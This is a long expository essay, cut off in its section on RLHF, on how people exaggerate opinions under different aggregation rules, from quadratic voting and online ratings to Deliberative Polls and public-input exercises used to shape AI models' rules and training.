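People sometimes answer a question they would rather have been asked, and this finding probably does carry over. In Gal and Rucker's example, a restaurant asks only about the food, and a diner who liked the food but not the service may rate the food low to complain about the service. Graham and Yair studied a political version in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*. Partisans tend to call a statement a fact if they agree with it and an opinion if they don't, but they do so less if they can first say whether they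 agree. An organiser who asks how strict a rule should be may likewise collect complaints about whoever proposed it, and a separate question about the proposer might help.

It is also unclear whether surveys should use the answers people give under pressure to be accurate. Bullock and colleagues found that unpaid answers to factual questions were more closely related to how people voted than paid answers were. Malka and Adelman conclude that the loyalty behind a partisan answer also guides behaviour outside the survey. That loyalty may be part of what a survey needs to measure when its purpose is to learn what people will support, even though it is a source of error in estimates of facts such as the unemployment rate.

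### A budget for strong opinions

Another way to discourage overstatement is to charge people more credits for stronger answers. Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl proposed for collective decisions, gives each person a fixed budget of credits to spend on votes for or against each item. Casting *k* votes on one item costs *k*² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 more and the third 5 more.

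Suppose a town gives each resident 100 credits to spend on ten proposals, and one resident spends them like this.

| Proposal | Votes | Cost in credits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the library open | 7 for | 49 |
| More buses | 5 for | 25 |
| A new car park | 4 against | 16 |
| More street trees | 3 for | 9 |
| Later closing times for bars | 1 against | 1 |
| The other five | 0 | 0 |

An eighth vote for the library would take 15 more credits. The resident could free 16 by cutting the votes for buses from five to three. On an ordinary scale, the resident could have strongly supported or opposed all five proposals.

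The rising price is meant to make votes proportional to how much people care. If a person gains *u* from each vote on an item and wants the largest total gain, they should spread their credits so that the last vote on every item gives the same gain per credit, which happens when the number of votes is proportional to *u*. Someone who cares about only two proposals, with strengths in the ratio 4 to 3, should cast 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, which costs 64 + 36 = 100 credits. If each vote cost one credit, they should put all 100 on the first.

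The method doesn't remove every reason to vote strategically. A resident who is sure that the library is safe may save credits for a proposal whose outcome is less certain, and their votes will then understate how much they care about the library.

### What the credits reveal

RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting*, a page by an organisation that promotes the method, says that answers to ordinary surveys cluster at the extremes and magnify polarization. Quarfoot and colleagues did find that answers moved towards the middle under quadratic voting. On most of the ten proposals, answers had a two-peaked or lopsided distribution on the ordinary scale and one closer to a bell curve under quadratic voting.

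However, the budget would produce much of this change even if everyone had answered the ordinary scale sincerely. A person can cast ten votes on one proposal only by casting none on the other nine, so answers at the ends of the scale will be rare. A bell curve of votes is therefore not evidence that the country is less divided than the ordinary survey suggested.

A better test is how well votes predict behaviour. Quarfoot and colleagues asked respondents which issues they would like more information about to take action. Respondents requested information on 42 per cent of the issues where they gave the top answer on the ordinary scale, and on 43 per cent of those where they cast three or more votes in favour. But people who had cast four or more votes were more likely to request it than those who had cast three, a distinction the ordinary scale does not make.

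Cavaillé and colleagues measured behaviour that required money or effort. In 2018 they randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to an ordinary scale, an ordinary scale followed by a question about personal importance, or quadratic voting. Everyone entered a lottery for 100-dollar prizes and decided how much of any prize they would give to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Some respondents later had the chance to write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

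People who gave stronger answers acted on them more under all three methods, but the relationship was steepest for quadratic voting. On gun control, moving from one end of the scale to the other predicted a change in donations 0.59 standard deviations larger with quadratic voting than with the ordinary scale. The relationship was also slightly steeper with the importance question than with the ordinary scale, but that difference could be due to chance.

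The credits seem to have added real information, although a steeper slope alone doesn't show this. If a new method simply squeezed everyone's answers halfway towards the centre, the slope would double, but so would its standard error. Cavaillé and colleagues report standard errors of similar size for all three methods.

Quadratic voting also revealed differences that the ordinary scale had hidden. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women on the ordinary scale, so it was hard to tell from those answers who cared most. Under quadratic voting, the people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women.

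Neither experiment shows that people at the ends of the ordinary scale were exaggerating. A person who favours gun control "a great deal" and keeps the 100 dollars may have described their opinion accurately. The results show that people who choose the most extreme answer care to very different degrees, but averaging counts their answers equally.

### The price of forced choices

Quadratic voting takes more effort than the ordinary scale. Quarfoot and colleagues' respondents watched a 90-second introduction and then spent about 30 seconds longer voting than people using the ordinary scale. They rated the experience 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 in the ordinary-scale group. They also revised their answers about five times on average instead of once, which the researchers take as a sign of thought, although some revisions may just have been attempts to make the arithmetic work. Completion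 rates were similar in that study, but in Cavaillé and colleagues' survey about 6 per cent dropped out under quadratic voting and 1 per cent under the ordinary scale.

The fixed budget can also distort answers. Unusually few of Quarfoot and colleagues' respondents cast zero votes on a proposal, perhaps because they spent leftover credits on issues they had no opinion about.

A more serious problem is that votes on one item depend on what else is on the list. Suppose two residents care equally about the library. The first cares about nothing else and casts ten votes for it. The second cares just as much about three other proposals and casts five votes for each of the four. An average of the library votes counts the second resident half as much as the first. An organiser who adds popular but unrelated proposals will lower the library's score without changing anybody's opinion of it.

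Quadratic voting is therefore better for finding out which of several issues matter most to each person than for measuring support for any one issue. The evidence also comes from surveys in which the votes had no binding effect, so it doesn't show how people would spend their credits if the result were binding.

### When raters can see the average

Online ratings are closer to the thermostat problem, because websites usually display the average so far, so raters can see whether it is above or below the rating they think is right. Suppose ten guests have given a hotel an average of 4.5 stars, and the next guest thinks it deserves 4. An honest rating would lower the average only to 4.45, while a rating of 1 would lower it to 4.18, much closer to 4. If another guest who also favours 4 stars comes next, a rating of 2 would bring the average to exactly 4.

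Online ratings tend to cluster at the ends of the scale. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The Polarity of Online Reviews*, collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, the majority of ratings were at the positive end, with some at the negative end and few in the middle.

Guests like the two above could produce this pattern, but so could honest guests who are more likely to post a rating when their opinion is extreme. Suppose 100 guests would honestly give a hotel the following ratings, and half of those with an extreme opinion post their rating, while a tenth of the rest do.

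| Stars | Guests | Ratings posted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |

Only 30 per cent of the guests have an extreme opinion, but 68 per cent of the ratings are extreme. The average rises only from 3.4 to 3.5 stars, so a reader who looked only at the average would not notice that some guests are missing from the ratings.

If everybody gave a rating, self-selection would disappear, but people who exaggerate to move the average would still do so. Schoenmueller and colleagues found that ratings were more polarized on platforms where customers were more selective about what they reviewed. Their experiments and surveys also supported self-selection as an important cause of this polarization. Graham and Huber found a similar effect in surveys, where people who chose to answer questions about political rumours gave more partisan answers than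 those who declined.

Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman examined how ratings change over time in *How Public Opinion Forms* (2008). Where giving an opinion took some effort and people could see earlier ones, later contributors tended to disagree with those opinions, which softened the overall view. They may have been trying to pull the average back, but the same pattern would also appear if people who agreed with the average saw no point in writing a review and those who disagreed wrote honest ones.

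Wu and Huberman's other results suggest that self-selection explains the disagreement better than attempts to correct the average. On sites where giving an opinion was easy, people tended to follow earlier opinions, and views became more extreme. If people were mainly trying to correct the average, they should have done so on these sites too. The disagreement appeared where effort kept some people away, as we would expect from self-selection.

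The data therefore favour self-selection as the main reason for extreme online ratings. They don't rule out exaggeration by some raters, especially when a product has so few ratings that one more can visibly move the average. To measure this exaggeration, a site would have to hide the average from a random half of its customers and ask everyone in both halves for a rating. If raters who could see the average gave more one-star ratings and more five-star ratings, self-selection could not explain the difference.

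## Discussion groups and citizens' assemblies

People usually answer surveys and review hotels alone. If they talk to each other first, their opinions may become more extreme before they report them, and changing the aggregation rule won't undo that. Like-minded people who talk freely tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, but groups with moderators and balanced information mostly don't.

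### Two ways to become more extreme

*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) called group polarization a striking regularity. Suppose six neighbours rate a plan to ban cars from the town centre at 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 out of 10, an average of 7. If they rate it at 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9 after discussion, the average has risen to 8.5 and the group has polarized. If they all end up at 7, they agree more than before but have not polarized.

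Group polarization differs from the everyday meaning of polarization, in which two camps move apart. If everyone in a country becomes keener on the same policy, the country has undergone group polarization, even though its political parties may be closer together.

Researchers usually give two explanations. One is that the arguments people hear are unbalanced. Suppose each of the six neighbours knows one argument for the ban that nobody else has thought of, and they all know the same argument against it. By the end of the evening, each has heard five new reasons to support the ban and none to oppose it. They may all become keener on the ban without anybody pressuring them.

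The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group. Someone who gave the plan a 6 may move to 8 to fit in. Someone who takes pride in being the keenest supporter may find that everyone else is keen too, and move to 10 to stay ahead.

New arguments change people's opinions, but comparison with others in the group may change only what they say. The main way to tell the difference is to ask people privately afterwards. If someone says 9 in front of the group but writes 6 on an anonymous form, the group has changed only their public answer.

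Private answers are also imperfect evidence. People may want to stay consistent with what they said aloud ten minutes earlier. If they know the organisers will average the forms, they can exaggerate as easily on an anonymous form as on any other.

### Mock juries and like-minded citizens

In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied how discussion affects punitive damages, the money a jury awards to punish a defendant. About 3,000 people served on more than 500 mock juries. Jurors first recorded their own judgments, then discussed the case until they agreed on a verdict.

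The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' earlier judgments. In 27 per cent of juries, the award was at least as high as the harshest member's original figure. The researchers attribute the increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one.

Some of the increase could arise simply because jurors compromise near the average of their preferred awards, which a few large figures can pull above the median. Suppose six jurors want to award $50,000, $100,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $2 million. The median is $150,000, but the average is about $492,000. A compromise near the average would be more than three times the median, even if no juror had become harsher. But this cannot explain awards as high as the harshest juror's figure.

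The results differed when people rated how severe the punishment should be instead of naming a sum. Discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. This is better evidence of group polarization, since compromising on the average would not normally push ratings towards the ends of a short scale. But a jury gives a joint verdict, which some members may have accepted without changing their minds.

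In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) also measured individual opinions. They put 63 Colorado citizens into ten groups, usually of six. The groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants stated their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion.

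The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. Members of the same group also became more alike in their views. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) stress in a later article, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, that even the anonymous opinions moved this way. The participants therefore seem to have changed their minds, or at least done more than go along with the group in public. They also had no reason to exaggerate strategically, because no policy depended on their answers.

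The experiment was small, with only 63 people in ten groups. Because members of a group influence each other, they provide much less evidence than 63 people who answer independently. All the groups were like-minded, so the results can't show whether mixed groups would have behaved differently.

### Putting opponents in the same room

In a Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public on an issue, bring the participants together to discuss it, and survey them again. The participants read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree with each other. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method and co-wrote the two large studies of it described here.

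*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on an event called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times but did not take part in the discussions.

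The researchers focused on 26 proposals that deeply divided the parties. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans the other, and most members of each party who had an opinion were on the same side as those who had chosen their party's end. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The researchers count 19 of these changes as statistically significant, including one where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour.

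The table shows how the average ratings changed for five of the proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Offer more visas to low-skilled workers | 7.28 → 8.17 | 4.52 → 6.38 | 2.76 → 1.79 |
| Raise the minimum wage to 15 dollars | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
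| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On the first four proposals, both parties moved in the same direction, one further than the other, rather than meeting in the middle. For example, Republicans became much more favourable to immigration, while Democrats, who already favoured it, became slightly more so.

The event could therefore reduce the gap between the parties and still produce group polarization in Sunstein's sense. If the two parties count equally, the average rating for more visas rose from 5.9 before the weekend to 7.3 afterwards. The participants as a whole had leaned slightly in favour and now leaned further that way. The results show that discussion can bring opponents closer together, but not that it makes a group's average opinion more moderate.

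After the weekend, fewer people gave the most extreme answers on at least one major issue, repealing the Affordable Care Act (the health insurance law known as Obamacare). The share of Republicans who gave repeal the maximum rating of 10 fell from 48 to 22 per cent, and the share of Democrats who gave it 0 fell from 58 to 50 per cent.

Fishkin and colleagues also followed the people in each party who had started at that party's end of the scale. On all 26 proposals, the two sides' average ratings moved closer together. Random variation in people's answers could produce some of this movement, because someone who starts at 0 or 10 can only stay put or move inwards. Comparison with the control group accounts for this, and the change was still significant on all 26 proposals.

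The organisers tried to keep social pressure out of the final answers. Participants filled in confidential questionnaires, the groups never voted or raised their hands, and moderators encouraged people to discuss arguments without announcing their own decision. Some pressure may have remained. Each party's members rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale after the weekend, and people may hesitate to give an extreme rating after spending three days with pleasant opponents.

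### Results from 21 Deliberative Polls

The second study, *Deliberative Distortions?* by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, pooled 21 Deliberative Polls because a single event could be unusual. Eleven were held in the United States and the rest in Britain, China, Australia, Bulgaria and the European Union. The data cover 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave the researchers 2,601 combinations of group and issue to examine.

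They measured group polarization as the movement of a group's average away from the midpoint of the scale. If *A*₁ is the average before discussion and *A*₂ the average afterwards, polarization is *A*₂ − *A*₁ when the group starts above the midpoint and *A*₁ − *A*₂ when it starts below. A negative number means the group moved towards the midpoint or past it.

| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Average | How often it was positive |
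|---|---|---|
| Movement of the group's average away from the midpoint | −2.2 points | 45% |
| Fall in the spread of opinions (standard deviation) | 1.3 points | 60% |

Groups moved towards the midpoint slightly more often than away from it, and their members became very slightly more alike. The average person's answer changed by about 20 points, so participants were not just sticking to their original opinions. The more advantaged members did not prevail either, since groups moved towards the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members a little less than half the time.

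The small shift towards the midpoint may not mean much, because random variation in people's answers would produce some movement in that direction, just as it makes people who start at 0 or 10 appear to moderate. The stronger finding is that the consistent polarization seen on all three issues in Colorado is missing from a much larger body of data.

Luskin and colleagues expect good discussion to correct distortions in people's opinions. People who have heard only one side may be too extreme, and people who have never thought about an issue may be too close to the middle. Discussion would make the first group more moderate and the second more extreme. The theory is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe what a person would think with unlimited information and time. Almost any mix of shifts toward and away from the middle would fit it, as long as neither direction dominated.

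Critics and supporters of discussion disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Sunstein (2000) accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the groups' unusual setting, including the materials participants receive on each issue.

### Which parts of the design matter

Unlike the control group, participants in America in One Room met opponents, read balanced material, questioned experts, had a moderator and spent a weekend away from their usual news. Comparing the two groups shows the combined effect of these differences, but not which of them produced it. Fishkin and colleagues say that earlier Deliberative Polls found little or no change among people who only received information, so the discussion probably matters. To separate the effects of the other differences, researchers have to vary them one at a time, as two experiments in Finland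 did.

For the first experiment, in 2012, researchers surveyed adults in the Turku region about immigration, left out people with middling views, and invited some of the others to a day of discussion. They randomly assigned participants to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four supporters and four opponents of immigration. Every group received balanced information and had a moderator and rules about giving reasons and respecting other opinions. A total of 207 people took part in 26 groups.

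The like-minded groups did not polarize as Sunstein's account would predict. People who opposed immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to other opponents. However, the strongest opponents were less likely to attend, so it is harder to know how a group of them would have behaved. Their absence does not explain why the opponents who came became more tolerant.

Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, examined the individuals in this experiment. Some became more extreme and others more moderate, but both kinds of people had similar backgrounds and learned during the discussion. Group pressure hardly mattered. A more extreme answer after a discussion therefore does not necessarily mean that something went wrong. They also found that people were more likely to turn further against immigration in groups with few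 immigrants. This is only an association, because random assignment by opinion did not control for the number of immigrants in each group.

In the second experiment, reported in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), researchers divided participants by whether they had positive or negative attitudes to a linguistic minority. They then randomly assigned people within each camp to groups with or without rules for good discussion. Only the groups without rules polarized. *Samtal om svenskan* ("Talking about Swedish"), by Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, similarly credits discussion rules combined with moderation for counteracting polarization in like-minded groups.

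| Study | Members of each group | Rules or moderators | What happened to opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Like-minded | No | More extreme |
| Finland, linguistic minority | Like-minded | No | More extreme |
| Finland, linguistic minority | Like-minded | Yes | No group polarization |
| Finland, immigration | Like-minded or mixed | Yes | Opponents of immigration became more tolerant, even among themselves |
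| America in One Room | Mixed | Yes | Parties usually closer together |

The Finnish experiments suggest that rules and moderators can prevent polarization even when everyone starts on the same side. Neither experiment included mixed groups without rules, so they don't show whether mixing alone would help. The experiments also covered different topics, and discussion may lead people to extreme views more easily on some topics than on others.

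Luskin and colleagues suspect that three other features matter. Groups that have to reach a decision, especially by consensus, may agree for the sake of agreeing. People who state a position publicly during the discussion may feel bound to it. A group of volunteers may share more opinions than a random sample would. These suggestions are reasonable, but Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have little systematic evidence about each feature's effect.

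None of these studies varied what participants knew about how the organisers would combine their answers, so the studies can't show how many people exaggerate to move an average. They can still help explain extreme opinions after a discussion.

### Forums about AI

Meta has used Deliberative Polling to ask the public how AI systems should behave. Its 2023 Community Forum on generative AI, run with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford, involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Recruiters aimed for a sample of the public in each country. Participants rated proposals in private questionnaires before and after discussing them online in small groups.

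A later forum asked about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In 2025 the Stanford laboratory extended the format to a group of companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. These forums produce ratings rather than an agreed text, and the ratings are only advice, which the companies can interpret as they like. A participant who wants to influence a company therefore has the same reason to overstate a preference as a resident advising a local authority.

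The forums use the Deliberative Poll format, so their participants probably face little pressure to agree with the group. The final ratings are therefore better evidence of private opinion than a show of hands would be. But someone who wants stricter limits on AI agents can still exaggerate by privately writing 10 instead of 7.

Citizens' assemblies usually aim to produce a written text instead. In early 2024, Belgium invited 60 people, chosen by lot, to spend three weekends drawing up recommendations on AI for the European Union. Members of such assemblies influence the result mainly through their proposals, objections and votes on the draft.

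Researchers at Google DeepMind had meanwhile tried using a language model to write such texts. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether the voting age should be lower. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and combined the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticised that statement, the system wrote revised versions, and the members chose between them.

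Most participants in these experiments were British people recruited online, and one part of the study used a sample chosen to resemble the British population. They took part by computer and did not talk to each other. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together.

The system did not average ratings, but participants who expected a compromise could still have overstated their opinions or criticisms to influence the draft. They had little reason to do so in a research study, because no law or policy depended on the text. Members of a real assembly would have a reason, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can draft an acceptable compromise when people are candid than when they exaggerate to influence the draft.

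### Exaggeration in the closing ratings

The closing questionnaire is the part of a Deliberative Poll that most resembles the shared thermostat. Discussion makes exaggerating easier in one respect, because after a weekend together people have a good idea whether the average will fall above or below their own preference.

Discussion may also make people feel more influential. Fishkin and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because one participant among a few hundred has more reason to think carefully than one voter among several million. But feeling influential could also tempt people to overstate their opinions. Confidential forms protect people from social pressure, but they also mean that nobody has to defend an exaggerated answer.

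As in any large group, the gain from exaggerating is tiny. In a forum of 526 people, someone who answers 10 instead of 7 raises the average by about 0.006 points. If the organisers reported a separate average for each group of 13, the same exaggeration would raise that group's average by 0.23 points, so publishing results for small groups increases the temptation to exaggerate.

The share of Republicans who answered 10 on the Affordable Care Act question fell by more than half, which probably would not have happened if many participants had decided during the weekend to exaggerate. Some may still have exaggerated while a larger number changed their minds. Others may have exaggerated from the start, since the first questionnaire used the same scale.

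Organisers could reduce the incentive to exaggerate by announcing in advance that they will report the median, or the share of people who rate a proposal above 5. Someone who moves from 7 to 10 does not change that share, but the share also hides real changes in strength. Republican support for repealing the Affordable Care Act fell from 69 to 48 per cent, and a reader given only those figures would not know that the proportion with the strongest possible view fell from 48 to 22 per cent. Organisers could publish the full distribution afterwards, as long as participants believe the decision will depend on the share or the median.

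A forum of this size could also measure exaggeration directly. Just before the closing questionnaire, the organisers would tell a random half of the participants that they will use the average of the answers, and the other half that they will use the median. With 263 people in each half, and about 40 per cent of answers in the median half at the ends of the scale, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a share 12 percentage points higher in the average half on a single question. Combining several questions could reveal a smaller effect. The organisers would have to keep their promise to both halves, for example by using each half's result for a different decision.

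### Bargaining over the wording

An assembly that has to agree on a text gives its members a different reason to exaggerate. Suppose it is deciding how quickly AI companies must report serious accidents. Most members want to allow 15 days, and one member wants 8. If the person drafting the text splits the difference, the member who asks for 8 days will get a deadline of 11.5 days, but could get exactly 8 by asking for 1. An arbitrator who chooses the midpoint between two offers creates the same problem.

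Members can also exaggerate how strongly they object. Suppose a recommendation needs the support of 80 per cent of a 60-member assembly, which is 48 votes. Any 13 members can then block it. If they quite like the draft but say they can't accept it without changes, the others may agree to those changes to save the recommendation. Nobody can easily tell whether the objection is sincere.

Discussion limits this kind of exaggeration. A member who asks for a one-day deadline has to justify it to people they will meet again at the next session, and a good moderator will ask how a company could investigate an accident so quickly. A person filling in a rating scale never has to answer such questions. But someone who has publicly insisted on one day may be embarrassed to settle for eight days.

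When members disagree about a number, such as a deadline, the assembly can avoid the bargaining by collecting everyone's figure in a secret ballot and writing the median into the text. This works if each member likes a deadline less the further it is from the one they want. When members disagree about wording, facilitators can prepare several complete versions and hold a secret vote. Members could still vote strategically among three or more versions, but they could no longer pull a compromise towards themselves by making an extreme demand.

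The assembly could also publish every recommendation with its level of support instead of dropping those below 80 per cent. Thirteen members who like a draft would then gain much less by threatening to vote against it, because they could no longer block it, only lower its reported support.

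## Surveys and preference data that shape AI models

AI developers also collect public opinion without convening an assembly, by asking people to vote on rules, rate a model's responses or choose between two of them. They use the answers to write guidelines or train the model. Each process combines the answers differently, so how much a participant can gain by exaggerating also varies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published accounts of their exercises don't report any test of whether participants exaggerated.

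### Voting on a chatbot's rules

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The 1,002 participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI.

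Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The instructions said that the rules would be used to train a chatbot and that its makers wanted it to behave in line with the public's values. As Huang and colleagues describe them, the instructions did not explain how the organisers would combine the votes.

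Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

An algorithm then grouped participants who had voted similarly, and found two groups. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. With groups of 700 and 300 people, for example, a statement supported by 86 per cent of each group would score 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. A statement supported by all of the large group and 53 per cent of the small group would have the same overall support but score only 0.53.

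The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution for Claude. The lowest score included was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent in each.

The researchers reworded the winning statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained a model with Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to choose between responses and learns from those choices. They trained a comparison model the same way, except that it used Anthropic's own constitution.

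About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The public's model did about as well as the comparison model in mathematics and language, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the comparison model refused to answer.

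On questions from American opinion surveys, however, the public's model matched the views of every political group slightly less well than the comparison model. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. People apparently wanted an impartial chatbot rather than one that agreed with them.

Polis gives participants little room to exaggerate because they can agree with each statement only once. Disagreeing lowers a statement's score no more than passing does, since the formula counts only agreement. But there were only 95 places for statements, so a participant could vote against ones they found acceptable to make room for their favourites.

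Participants could also gain influence by copying the smaller group's voting record. Suppose 100 people from the large group and 40 from the small one vote on a statement, and 90 per cent of each group agree with it. One person changing their vote would then change the score by 0.009 in the large group and by 0.0225 in the small one, two and a half times as much.

Probably few participants tried this, since it required knowing the formula. They also had little reason to, because they mostly agreed with one another. On the typical statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points.

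*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, since the smaller group could block anything it disliked. But it could not get a rule adopted that the larger group opposed, and people with unusual views who did not form their own group had no such power to block. The organisers also had considerable power, because they decided which statements to remove and how to merge the rest.

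### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. They reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, rather than reading the Spec itself. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and rated criteria for a good response, to which they could add their own.

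A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them.

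OpenAI then adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others, taking into account its safety policy and existing plans. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists tailored political content and erotica for adults as the two changes OpenAI did not adopt. OpenAI did not check the final wording with participants, and acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

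No fixed rule linked the answers to the outcome, so the survey was advisory, like most public consultations. A participant could still have tried to influence the advice by ranking a decent response last or overstating an objection in the written explanation. The automated method would have treated an insincere ranking the same as an honest one. But exaggerating effectively would have been difficult, because participants saw only their own prompts and couldn't know which rankings would lead to a proposal.

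### Ratings that OpenAI averaged

The survey's ratings of criteria resemble the thermostat problem more closely. In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published a dataset built from these ratings in *CoVal*. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether a response should meet or avoid the criterion, and the size showed how much they cared. After cleaning, the dataset covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, with an average of about 17 people working on each prompt.

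Hitzig and colleagues score a response by adding up the contributions of the criteria it meets and dividing by the highest achievable score. If *n* people gave a criterion an average rating of *m*, it contributes *m* × *n*^(1/4). If one of 17 raters gives a 10 instead of their honest rating of 4, the average rises by about 0.35 points.

Participants have much more influence over criteria they write themselves, because nobody else rates those. If 16 people give a shared criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person writes and rates 10 also contributes 10. If that person's honest rating was 5, exaggerating doubled the criterion's weight.

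Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version that keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen mainly for their high average ratings. A criterion that one person rated 10 therefore ranks above one that 17 people rated 6 on average. The researchers adjusted scores when they merged similar criteria, which may have reduced this advantage.

In its account, OpenAI does not mention telling participants that it would average their ratings, and the scoring formula appeared months after they answered. They could still have guessed that strong ratings would count for more. Many may have given a 10 simply because the criterion seemed obviously right.

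In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. A given person preferred the response with the higher score just over 60 per cent of the time. The scores also put about three quarters of pairs in the same order as the group as a whole did. The ratings therefore contain information about what people want, but this doesn't rule out exaggeration, because the scores would have ranked the responses in the same order if everyone had doubled their ratings.

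Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare five versions of GPT-5, but did not report changing any model because of them. They present the dataset as a tool for diagnosis and research. The dataset is public, so other researchers could replace the averages with medians and see how often the ranking of responses changes. That would show how much extreme ratings affect the rankings, but not whether those ratings were sincere.

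### Two other exercises from 2026

The Anthropic Public Record, a far larger survey, gave people much less reason to exaggerate. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans for it in late 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the first results. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, so they could not claim to care intensely about all of them.

Respondents also rated their worries on a five-point scale, but Anthropic counted everyone who gave a 2 or higher as worried. By this measure, 64 per cent worried about losing jobs to AI. Overstating a mild worry could not raise that figure, but the figure does not show how strong the worries were. Anthropic did not report changing a model as a result of the survey.

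In the most recent exercise, from November 2026, AI agents deliberated about AI policy on people's behalf. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, reports that the agents reliably moved policies towards the preferences of the people they represented, and that they had more influence when instructed to be wordier or less cooperative.

A person could therefore gain influence by asking for a stubborn representative, without misstating any preferences, but the result doesn't show how many people would do so. In the preregistered part of the study, 746 people tried the process. They preferred it to giving their input to a single AI model, although most would rather have taken part in the discussion themselves.

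### Learning from pairs of responses

Most of the human judgments used to train language models come from simpler tasks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer pools many of these choices and fits a reward model, a program that gives each response a score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

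The usual formula for fitting the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is

e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73 per cent. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that best explain people's choices.

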